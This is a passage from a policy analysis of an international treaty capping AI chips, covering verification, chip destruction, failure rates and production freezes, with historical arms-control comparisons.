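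Japan accepted the lower total after the other powers agreed to limit their Pacific bases. The United States could not build new fortifications or naval bases on most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. Britain accepted similar limits in Hong Kong and on many of its islands, and Japan accepted them on several of its island groups. Without strong forward bases, an American fleet would have had more trouble fighting near Japan, so Japan could feel safer with fewer ships. A similar approach for AI would lengthen a rival's breakout time without cutting its chips. State B might accept a lower ceiling if State A kept its chips where other countries could quickly disable them.

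The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons, and new ones could carry guns of up to 8 inches. Navies that could no longer compete in battleships began to build large cruisers close to those limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap, and the competition went on for eight years until the London treaty of 1930 set total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines (text in the National Library of New Zealand). Under a chip treaty, states might similarly compete in gaming processors, chips just below the legal definition of an AI chip, or research into algorithms that need fewer chips.

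Japan's navy had been divided over the treaty since the negotiations, and officers who wanted equality with the United States and Britain gained influence in the 1930s. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, after more than a decade under the lower ratio, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan also left the talks on a successor treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed without it. State B might likewise tolerate a low ceiling while it is weak and reject it once it can build its own chips in quantity.

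The comparison with the naval treaty is most useful for politics and loopholes. Battleships, like AI chips, were expensive products of heavy industry, and the power with the largest building program agreed to the largest cut. The treaty is a much less useful guide to enforcement. 19FortyFive notes that it benefited greatly from battleships being easy to define and hard to hide. The parties had to report new ships and their dimensions, but the treaty provided for no inspectors. Chips are small enough to move by truck, and finding undeclared data centers is a separate problem.

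A numerical cap on AI chips would also need revising far more often than one on battleships. The treaty generally let navies replace a capital ship only after 20 years and banned most new construction for ten, whereas AI chips usually last only a few years and their total capacity worldwide has recently more than tripled each year. A cut in chips would hurt businesses as well as armed forces, because private companies own most AI chips and rent them to customers, while governments owned the battleships and earned no money from them. Finally, a few extra battleships gave a navy a modest advantage, but a few extra weeks of computing might let a state complete a system that no rival could match.

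### Checking the count

To verify a cap on ownership, inspectors must confirm that a state has counted its declared chips correctly and that it has no others. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, each party has 120 days to declare its chip clusters in a register that lists the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, so a state cannot report chips as broken, drop them from the register and then secretly repair them.

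A register like this cannot catch a breakout by itself, because State A could use its original stock to complete the dangerous run three times between quarterly updates. The register gives inspectors a baseline, but they need continuous monitoring to warn them of a breakout.

Inspectors could begin without new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Serial numbers would let them check a random sample against the register. If State A had secretly moved 1 percent of its registered chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But this method can't detect chips that were never registered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposes tracking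 random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This would work better for new chips than for those sold before anyone kept such records.

Governments may worry that a list of data centers would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. They consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than details of what the chips are doing, because those details could expose model weights and algorithms. In this respect, a cap on ownership is easier to verify than a cap on training runs.

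Because any one method can fail, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each is a largely independent set of methods that could, if fully developed, check both how declared chips are used and whether a state has large undeclared clusters:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity or refuse forbidden work | Hackers have often defeated such features, and insecure chips may need replacing |
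| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use and other signals with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise, so small violations can escape notice |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
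| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The value of several layers depends on how independent they are. If the six layers were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, a cheat would escape them all less than 2 percent of the time. But whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work depend on people who know about the violation. If a state confined the secret to a few trusted staff, those three layers might succeed or fail together, which would raise the chance of escape to about 6 percent. Automation could make such secrecy easier by reducing the number of engineers who need to know.

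The layers also differ in how ready they are. Baker and colleagues think that governments could use the layers that rely on people fairly soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing insecure chips would be especially costly, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would come to $120 billion. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to depend heavily on inspectors, informants and spies.

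However, a cap on ownership can work without a perfect count. If State A exceeded its cap of 3 million chips by 5 percent, its breakout would be less than five days faster. It would need almost 1.9 million undeclared chips to eliminate its 37-day margin. State B, which takes longer to stop, would need only about 580,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's chips may be impossible to trace to an owner, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. On these numbers, a hidden stock of that size would be enough for State B to break out but not for State A. State B would therefore need the stricter search for undeclared chips even though it had the lower cap, and it might see this as a second penalty.

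Disputes over such details can narrow a treaty's scope even when both sides want one. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number, and later that year they signed a narrower treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

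## Retiring and destroying chips

If a treaty caps State A at 4.9 million chips, State A has 5.1 million too many. It could switch them off, store them, strip parts out of them or destroy them. The cheapest options are also the easiest to undo, so State A's choice affects how much its breakout slows. The parties would also have to agree on how fast to retire the chips. American officials worked on a similar problem for nuclear weapons in 1983.

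### Two old for one new

In January 1983, Senator William Cohen proposed a "build-down", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each eliminate two older strategic weapons for every new one they added, according to documents published by the State Department. In an April letter quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Cohen and two other senators urged President Reagan to apply the same ratio to nuclear warheads. The rule would have let both countries modernize their forces while the totals fell. Reagan took up the idea in October and sent negotiators to Geneva with a proposal for a "mutual, guaranteed build-down" (Reagan Library, 1983).

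Officials had spent the summer finding problems with it. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*, Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, passed on an interagency study's warning that a country could avoid cuts by not modernizing. The Soviet Union had newer weapons, so it could wait to replace them. In another analysis among the State Department documents, the Soviet force could stay at about 2,400 missiles and bombers while the American one fell to 1,443. Intelligence agencies also could not always tell a new weapon from an improved old one. In his September memorandum, Clark therefore favored a fixed annual cut of about 5 percent of the starting total. Each side would go from 8,800 warheads to a floor of 5,000 in a little over eight years, regardless of what it built.

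A build-down for chips would have similar problems. It would have to count computing capacity, because if State A retired two H100s for each new chip that was four times as fast, every swap would add two H100-equivalents to its stock. A two-for-one rule based on capacity would halve State A's stock by the time it had replaced all its old chips. State A could then complete the dangerous run in 58.5 days with its remaining 5 million H100-equivalents, which is still a day and a half too fast. The rule also wouldn't require State A to retire any chips if it stopped buying new ones.

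The rule would not change the ten-to-one ratio if both states followed it, since State B's stock would halve too. A floor would solve this. If it were set at 4.9 million chips, State A would have to build down to that level, while State B could keep buying normally until it reached it. A fixed annual cut would close the loophole for a state that stops buying chips, but 5 percent a year is much too slow, because State A would need ten years to shed 5.1 million chips, and the training compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen threefold in a single year.

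Even a one-for-one rule would help, because an agreement that pauses AI development but lets computing capacity grow becomes less stable every month. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which compute doubles every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up in secret with the leader's frozen position. After two years it would need less than six, which leaves the leader half as long to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. That figure depends on assumed costs and benefits, but a one-for-one rule would hold total capacity constant and so remove the growth that causes the result.

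### From power-off to destruction

The table below shows how much each way of retiring 5.1 million chips would slow State A. It assumes that the other 4.9 million start the dangerous run immediately, and that the retired chips join once State A has restored them. The restoration times are illustrative.

| Method | What inspectors check | Time to reverse | State A's breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retirement | Nothing | None | 29 days |
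| Power-off | Electricity use, generators and heat | 1 day | 30 days |
| Sealed storage | Seals, cameras and serial numbers | 30 days | 45 days |
| Networking removed | Cables and switches, on site and in storage | 45 days | 52 days |
| Memory removed | Stripped chips and the removed memory | Over 60 days | 60 days |
| Destruction | Serial numbers beforehand, remains afterward | Impossible without new chips | 60 days |

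Powering chips off is the least intrusive option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could confirm it by measuring a data center's power draw, checking for backup generators and perhaps using thermal imaging, without seeing what the chips had been doing. If only some servers were off, inspectors would need cameras or visits. But powering chips off adds less than a day to State A's breakout time, because State A only has to turn the electricity back on.

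For sealed storage, inspectors would match the chips against the register, seal the containers and install cameras. Nuclear inspectors routinely use seals and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place at nuclear sites around the world, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. To use the chips again, State A would have to break the seals, move the chips back, reconnect them and test them.

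Removing the fast networking lets the chips keep earning money. Training requires much more communication between chips than inference, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could let chips answer customers' questions but not train a large model together. Inspectors could hold the fast cables and switches elsewhere. However, State A might have unregistered spares, and better methods of distributed training would make slow connections less of an obstacle.

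Memory is harder to put back because manufacturers build an AI chip's high-speed memory into the same package as its processor. Reattaching it would take specialized factory equipment and might not work. In practice, removing the memory is close to destroying the chip, though the memory might be reusable.

Destruction is the most durable method, but inspectors must verify it. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and it forbids states from destroying chips without supervision. Otherwise, State A could report that it had shredded a million chips and send them to a secret site. Supervisors would have to use approved methods and record the result in a destruction certificate. The draft also bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission, which would keep State A from building new chips with memory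 from old ones.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a rule that would make diversion easier to prove. States could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. If inspectors found a large number of chips anywhere else, that would be a violation, whatever they were being used for.

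According to the 1983 study, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that they could monitor the destruction of submarines and missile launchers, but thought warhead destruction would be difficult to monitor. Chips are small like warheads, so satellites would be little help and inspectors would have to watch in person. Data centers, like launchers, are large enough to see from above. If State A also dismantled the power and cooling equipment that served the retired chips, other states could observe some of the work by satellite, and any chips that had not been destroyed would be harder to use.

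In the example, any method that takes at least 60 days to reverse slows State A as much as destruction does, but only if State A starts reversing it on the day it decides to break out. Agreements can also collapse slowly and in public, which gives a state years to bring its equipment back into use.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied heavily on storing centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. Iran had about 19,000. Good Morning America reported that Iran would keep no more than 6,104 for ten years and put the other 13,000 in storage monitored by the IAEA. Iran's estimated breakout time would rise from two or three months to a year. Iran later removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

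David Albright, a former weapons inspector, had wanted Iran's surplus centrifuges destroyed. The Tower quotes his warning that Iran could reinstall them and reduce its breakout time to far less than a year. *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran*, from the think tank he founded, the Institute for Science and International Security, argued that a return to the old situation should take years rather than months.

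Defenders of storing Iran's centrifuges argued that reinstalling them would be slow. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* points out that centrifuges tend to break if technicians install them too quickly. Even during a rapid expansion from late 2011 to late 2013, Iran installed only about 11,000. At that pace, reinstalling 13,000 would have taken more than two years.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran stopped carrying out its commitments a year later, according to the IAEA (2025). In 2021, Iran also ended the extra monitoring that the deal required, Iran International reports. The deal's checks had included continuous monitoring to verify that stored centrifuges stayed in storage or were used only to replace broken ones, according to a separate IAEA report. By November 2024, Iran's breakout time had fallen to a week or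 less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

But most of the stored machines seem to have contributed little to this. JINSA (2022), a US security institute critical of the deal, counted 6,272 first-generation centrifuges installed in February 2022, barely more than the deal allowed. The count would have been much higher if Iran had reinstalled the thousands in storage. Iran was also running about 1,900 advanced centrifuges, each roughly four to six times as productive as a first-generation one, and together they had more capacity than all the older ones. By September 2025, Albright's institute put the installed total at about 22,000, including 14,700 advanced machines, according to Iran International.

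Some of the advanced centrifuges may have come out of storage. The deal had also put Iran's existing advanced models in storage, according to The Free Press Journal's *Iran confirms it has moved centrifuges for nuclear enrichment to underground site*. By late 2020, Iran had moved a first group of advanced centrifuges into an underground hall where the deal allowed only first-generation ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Finishes Moving First Batch of Advanced Centrifuges Underground*. But Iran must have built most of the 14,700 after the deal, because it had far fewer before. Its growing stock of enriched uranium shortened the breakout time further, much as saved model weights might let a state start a training run partway through.

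So destroying the 13,000 would probably not have prevented the collapse in breakout time, because Iran could still make better machines. Likewise, State A could replace shredded chips with faster ones if its factories kept running. Destroying chips has the biggest advantage over storing them when production has also stopped, because stored chips are then the quickest way back to a large stock.

When governments tried to revive the deal in 2022, Iran would have been storing advanced centrifuges, so storage looked much riskier. JINSA estimated that Iran's breakout time would be only 6.5 months if it could store and reinstall them. Albright's institute estimated five to six months, as JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges* reports. By the same logic, a treaty that allowed some storage should require State A to destroy its newest chips first, although their owners would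 want to give up the oldest.

The Brookings argument for storage is also weaker for chips because they are much quicker to install than centrifuges. If world capacity grew 3.3-fold again in 2026, data centers were adding about 5 million H100-equivalents every 40 days. Most of those chips needed new buildings and power connections, while State A could return stored chips to their original sites unless the treaty had removed the equipment there.

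### Keeping the chips or dismantling everything

Scher and colleagues would keep most chips, though they acknowledge that this could make breakout time too short. They write that if governments scrapped existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They still prefer to keep the chips because they think inspectors can track them and check their use, and because people could go on using existing AI systems safely. Letting members own chips would also reward countries for joining, since non-members could not buy them.

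This choice is reasonable if other states can stop State A within 29 days, but the draft does not give a response time. Scher and colleagues rely partly on keeping chips in declared facilities that other states could disable, which might make the response much faster. Where inspectors cannot be sure that chips are obeying the rules, the draft requires owners to switch them off and inspectors to keep verifying that they are off. This requirement adds half a day in the example.

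Other advocates want to dismantle both the chips and the factories. Without chips, a breakout would start with years of industrial work that others could easily see. Governments would not have to monitor what everyone did with AI, and they would be less tempted to bomb a rival's data centers in a crisis. The industry is easier to close now, while it is concentrated in the United States and allied countries, than it would be after it had spread. Companies would receive buyouts, and the authorities would pay anyone who handed in stray chips, perhaps well above the market price.

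Full dismantling would also make the gap between the two states much less important. If State A needed ten years to rebuild and State B needed fifteen, both margins would be so long that neither state would have much reason to fear the other's head start. The losses would be enormous, however. People would lose AI services they already use, and because some factories make both AI chips and chips for phones, the parties would have to decide which production lines could stay open. They could also no longer attract members by promising access to chips. These rebuilding times would hold only if nobody had kept a secret stock of chips.

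### Hidden chips after a deep cut

Suppose State A hides 200,000 chips. They would now be 2 percent of its stock and hardly affect its breakout time, but they would matter more as the declared stock shrinks.

| State A's declared chips | Breakout without hidden chips | Breakout with 200,000 hidden chips | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 60 days | 57 days | 4 percent |
| 1 million | 293 days | 244 days | 17 percent |
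| 100,000 | 2,926 days | 975 days | 67 percent |
| None | Impossible until State A rebuilds | 1,463 days | Not applicable |

The hidden chips shorten State A's breakout by 17 percent at a cap of 1 million and by two thirds at a cap of 100,000. Even so, State A's breakout would take 975 days under the lower cap and 244 under the higher one, so hidden chips are not a reason to prefer a high cap. But they do make the parties unequal, especially under the lower cap. If both states have a cap of 100,000 and only State A cheats, it has three times as many chips as State B, compared with 20 percent more at a cap of 1 million.

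State A could also train in secret on its 200,000 hidden chips first, then add its declared chips and finish within the 60-day response time. The secret phase would last about three years with a cap of 1 million, and about three years and nine months with a cap of 100,000. Destroying another 900,000 declared chips would therefore delay State A by only nine months. After a cut to 1 million, searching for hidden chips would probably do more good than cutting further, though it is uncertain how many chips a state could hide.

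The destruction program could become a source of hidden chips. If State A had to destroy 5.1 million chips and 4 percent of the destruction certificates were false, about 200,000 chips would survive. Supervision therefore has to be very accurate, especially if deeper cuts are to follow. States would also have a strong reason to hide chips before the count began if they knew they would have to destroy most of what they declared. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by first agreeing on a register and moderate cuts, then setting deeper cuts only after inspectors had gained confidence in the count.

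### What destruction would cost

At the 2025 price used earlier, the 51 percent cut comes to about $160 billion worth of chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) gives a range of $200,000 to $300,000 for eight H100-equivalents, which would put the total between about $130 billion and $190 billion. Newer chips usually offer more computing per dollar, so replacing the same capacity today might cost less.

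These prices are for new chips, and State A would naturally prefer to scrap old ones. But because of rapid growth, it would not have enough old chips. If its stock had grown as fast as the world's, chips less than a year old would make up about 70 percent of its capacity. After scrapping everything older, State A would still have to destroy about 2.1 million nearly new H100-equivalents.

The loss would be larger if data centers stood empty. The Inner Mongolia site described earlier cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power supply. At that rate, facilities for 5.1 million H100-equivalents would cost about $400 billion. Owners could recover some of this by using the sites for other computing or selling the electricity. Scher notes that an H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so the cut would free enough power for roughly five million homes.

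Private companies would bear most of these losses unless governments compensated them. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays the owner. Scher and colleagues mention this as a possible legal route for moving chips into monitored facilities, and the same principle could apply to destroying them. The price would be contentious because a ban on large training runs might reduce demand for chips before the government bought them, while a shortage caused by the cuts might raise their value. If the government promised to refund the purchase price, companies could buy extra chips at public expense while the talks went on. Refunding only chips bought before an early cutoff date would prevent this.

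Buybacks could also recover some hidden chips. Buying 200,000 chips at double the 2025 price would cost about $12 billion, less than a tenth of the value destroyed in the main cut. Smugglers and companies might well sell, but a government hiding chips to break out would not.

Scher compares the task with the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Annual sales of those chemicals were about $10 billion, whereas NVIDIA's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Sales and share value aren't directly comparable, but the chip industry clearly has far more money at stake and would resist accordingly. Sealed storage would cost less at first than destruction because the chips could return to use if the agreement ended. A slower build-down would also cost less, since State A could retire chips already near the end of their working lives,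 but State B would remain exposed to a fast breakout in the meantime.

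## Halting chip production and letting old chips wear out

AI chips break, and their owners normally replace them. If AI chip production stopped, both states' stocks would shrink without anyone having to destroy working chips. How fast they shrank would depend on how often chips fail, and the most widely quoted failure rate is probably about ten times too high.

### Equal losses and a wider gap

If a fraction f of a stock fails each year and nobody replaces it, the number of chips left after t years is:

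N(t) = N0 × (1 − f)^t

N0 is the number of chips when the freeze begins. If f is 9 percent, the widely quoted rate, State A's 10 million chips would fall to 9.1 million after one year and 8.3 million after two. The stock would halve in about 7.35 years and reach 4.9 million, the level at which State A's margin is zero, in about 7.6 years.

State B's stock would halve in the same time, so State A would still have ten times as many chips. But halving both stocks would double both breakout times, so State A's lead in days would also double. State A's breakout would take 58.5 days instead of 29 and State B's 585 instead of 293, so State A's lead would grow from 263 days to about 527.

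Both margins still improve, State A's from −31 days to −1.5 and State B's from +233 to +525. The wider gap between them matters if State B hopes to deter State A by responding with its own run, because a run that State B started on day 10 would finish almost 18 months after State A's, rather than nine months after.

Unequal failure rates would narrow the gap in days only if State A's chips failed at more than ten times the rate of State B's, because a 1 percent loss adds ten times as many days to State B's breakout as to State A's. An older stock in State A would help if old chips fail more often, but a state that has been buying chips quickly has mostly new ones.

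A freeze that binds State A first would narrow the gap far more. Suppose State A gets no new chips while State B adds 500,000 a year, and both lose 9 percent of their stock each year. After 7.6 years, State A has 4.9 million chips and State B has about 3.3 million. State A's breakout then takes 60 days and State B's takes roughly 90, so the gap shrinks to about a month and neither margin is negative. State B would eventually need a ceiling too, because at that rate its stock would pass 4.9 million after about 20 years.

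In the short run, a freeze helps mainly by stopping growth. If State A's chip stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, a breakout begun a year from now would take only nine days. With a freeze and 9 percent yearly losses, it would take 32 days. Better algorithms could easily outpace those losses, though, since the training compute required has historically fallen about threefold a year.

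### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

The 9 percent figure comes from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, a family of language models. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the largest model trained for 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, with 419 unexpected interruptions. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, attributes 148 of these to faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that NVIDIA makes) and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. These 220 interruptions amount to about nine a year for every 100 chips.

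But Meta counted job interruptions, and most of them did not destroy a chip. The chips in a training run work synchronously, so one error can halt thousands of them. After most memory errors, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one and the job restarts. *Leto* (2026) distinguishes faults after which training can resume on the same hardware from "fatal" ones that require a reset, repair or replacement, so even a fatal fault may leave the chip usable.

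Meta has since made such faults rarer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, accounted for 7.4 percent of these interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, that is less than one such interruption per 100 GPUs per year. However, some of the improvement came from isolating faulty GPUs, which may never have returned to service.

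*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct count of dead chips on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s, the model before the H100, in 895 days, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.36 and 0.82 percent a year. Almost none of the more than 16,000 serious errors the GPUs logged over the same periods led to a replacement.

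Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. The two failures among the H100s are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent a year. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than many in AI data centers, with average utilization of 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. The rate could rise with age, because each GPU can replace at most 512 faulty memory rows. Both of the H100s that the operators replaced had failed to remap rows after memory errors.

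*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that a much higher share of computing capacity, 30 percent, fails each year. It bases this on Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, whose GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But in the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets, over 95 percent of GPUs were still working after three years, according to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. At a failure rate of 30 percent a year, only about a third would still have been working. Titan's GPUs also had a defect, and failures accelerated after several years, particularly where the chips ran hot. Titan is therefore better evidence of the effects of heat and age than of a normal failure rate.

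| Yearly loss | Basis | Time for a stock to halve | Time until State A's margin is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | GATE's reading of Titan | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 9 percent | Llama 3 interruptions, counted as dead chips | 7.35 years | 7.6 years |
| 0.82 percent | H100s replaced on Delta | 84 years | 87 years |
| 0.36 percent | A100s replaced on Delta | 192 years | 199 years |

The last two rows aren't reliable forecasts, since no chip has run for 80 years. But even at 3 percent, the top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s, State A would need almost 24 years. On this evidence, attrition is far too slow to replace deliberate cuts.

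### Why owners retire working chips

AI chips have a reputation for short lives partly because owners stop using them for demanding work long before they break. CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports experts' estimates that a chip is useful for training large language models for 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several years more. Epoch AI found that, for chip designs since NVIDIA's V100, developers last used a design to train one of the ten largest models at the time a median of 3.9 years after its release.

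Cloud companies keep chips for longer than that. Zeoli reports that Google Cloud rented out P100s until nine years after their launch, that Microsoft's Azure kept V100s for eight years, and that both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. He traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google architect. Executives have an interest in making their chips sound durable, but they also have direct knowledge of the machines they describe.

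Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why an owner might scrap a chip that still works. A data center has a limited supply of electricity, and newer chips do more computing per watt, so an old chip can end up using power that a new one would use more profitably. A production freeze would remove this reason because there would be no new chips to install. Owners would also expect higher rents and spend more on repairs. Zeoli estimates that, even with newer chips on the market, a six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. Treaty drafters who assumed that owners would keep retiring chips as they do today would therefore overestimate how quickly stocks would shrink.

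### Spares, repairs and false deaths

State A could slow attrition further by keeping some of its chips switched off. Suppose it runs 5 million and keeps 5 million as spares. If idle chips did not wear at all, State A would lose 450,000 chips in the first year at a 9 percent failure rate, instead of 900,000. Idle chips probably last longer, given how strongly heat affected Titan, although some may fail when restarted. Putting chips in sealed storage would therefore probably slow attrition too.

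Many server failures occur in parts other than the AI chip, such as drives, cables, fans and power supplies. Faulty drives caused some of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Owners could still buy these parts under a freeze on AI chips. Repairing the chip itself would be harder, because its processor and memory share a package, but owners could move working GPUs out of broken servers to keep more of the stock in use.

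Attrition also gives a state a way to hide chips. If negotiators expect 9 percent of chips to fail each year but the real rate is 0.82 percent, State A could report 900,000 failures in the first year when it had only 82,000. It could then run the other 818,000 chips in an undeclared data center. The draft by Scher and colleagues guards against this by counting broken chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

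### Where a freeze could act

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a freeze would have few targets. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale or quality. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC made most AI chips in 2025 on versions of a single manufacturing process, which probably ran in only two or three plants.

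The choice of stage determines how quickly a freeze takes effect and who else suffers:

| Stage to halt | Main companies | Effect on AI chips | Effect on other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Slows new plants, but existing plants keep producing | Slows expansion of all advanced chipmaking |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC | Stops new processors | Hits phone chips if whole plants close |
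| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stops most new AI chips once stored memory runs out | Small |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Stops assembly, though companies could store finished parts | Small to moderate |

A halt at the memory and packaging stages would affect AI chips most directly. A halt on new lithography machines as well would keep the industry from expanding elsewhere in the meantime. Neither the United States nor China could impose all of these halts alone, because much of the supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

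China's own plants complicate a freeze. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, is years behind TSMC, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain producing some notable AI chips. The estimate by Tang and Tran implied that Chinese plants would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. If a freeze covered only the foreign companies, American supply would almost stop while China kept building. This would bind the leader first and narrow the gap, but American negotiators would probably refuse it for that reason. A freeze on both countries would need inspectors in Chinese plants too.

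### Checking that production has stopped

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF treaty) provides a precedent for monitoring factories. For 13 years, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor plants that had made the banned missiles. They watched the perimeter and the gates, weighed departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-rayed some of them. They could not go inside the plants or the vehicles.

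Gate checks would work less well for chips, since a delivery van could carry hundreds, and inspectors cannot tell from the outside what a chip does. If a plant has closed completely, inspectors can check that it is drawing little power and receiving no silicon wafers. If it still makes phone chips, inspectors would have to work inside, probably at the testing and packaging stages. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to be easy to recognize there by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. Future designs could look different, so the inspectors' criteria would need updating. The IAEA publishes guidelines for building nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect, and chipmakers could follow similar ones when they build or refit plants.

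Inspectors must also be confident that no secret plant exists. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently make frontier AI chips covertly, because the plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. If the compute needed for dangerous AI fell far enough, a state could use simpler chips from a smaller plant. Even then, they argue, the plant would be easier to find than the data center it supplied. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

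A successful freeze would simplify the search for undeclared chips, because inspectors would have to find only those that existed when the agreement began. If production continued, they would also have to keep checking that no new chips were diverted to hidden sites.

### A halt only where monitoring fails

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would halt AI chip production only at plants that inspectors cannot track, and a plant could resume once the treaty's technical body approved its monitoring. Other plants would continue to supply declared data centers. Members could normally trade chips with each other, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The draft controls equipment more strictly because a chip lasts a few years, whereas a plant can produce chips for many, and a country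 might join the agreement, build a chip industry and then leave.

The same article would let the council limit total yearly production, so that members could replace old chips and expand modestly without building up a stockpile. The right limit depends on the real failure rate. If the council assumed that 9 percent of chips failed each year, State A could build 900,000 replacements a year. If only 82,000 actually failed, its stock would grow by about 8 percent a year and double in about nine years. A rule allowing one new chip for each certified dead one would avoid this problem if it compared computing capacity and not just the number of chips.

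Scher and colleagues consider a complete production ban as a fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures fail. Fewer chips could then be diverted, but the world would lose the useful work the new chips would have done. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to confirm that they had closed or were making something else. The draft's approach is easier for industry to accept, but it gives up attrition almost entirely, and the council's production limits would determine the ratio between State A and State B.

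### Lost products and early stockpiles

The most obvious objection to a freeze is the harm to phones, computers and other products whose chips come from the same plants. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have relatively small side effects, and a freeze limited to AI chips could also spare most other electronics. Chipmakers would still lose a very profitable business. NVIDIA's data center sales alone exceeded $115 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to Princeton CITP.

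Stockpiling is a more serious problem, because companies would have a strong incentive to buy as many chips as possible before a freeze. At the recent world growth rate, six months of negotiations would take State A from 10 million chips to about 18 million, even without a rush to buy. Its breakout time would fall to 16 days. Attrition of 9 percent a year would take more than six years to remove the extra chips, and attrition at Delta's H100 rate would take more than 70 years. Companies also have the money to speed up their orders. Zeoli reports that the four largest buyers planned to invest about $670 billion in 2026, up from roughly $380 billion the year before.

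An early cutoff date, like the one for refunds, would remove much of the incentive to stockpile. Owners would have to surrender any chips above their state's stock on that date or hand them to inspectors for storage. The same date should apply to parts, because a company with a warehouse of finished processors and memory could assemble them quickly if the freeze ended. But governments would need good records to enforce the date, and they might not have them when the talks began.

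### Restarting the plants

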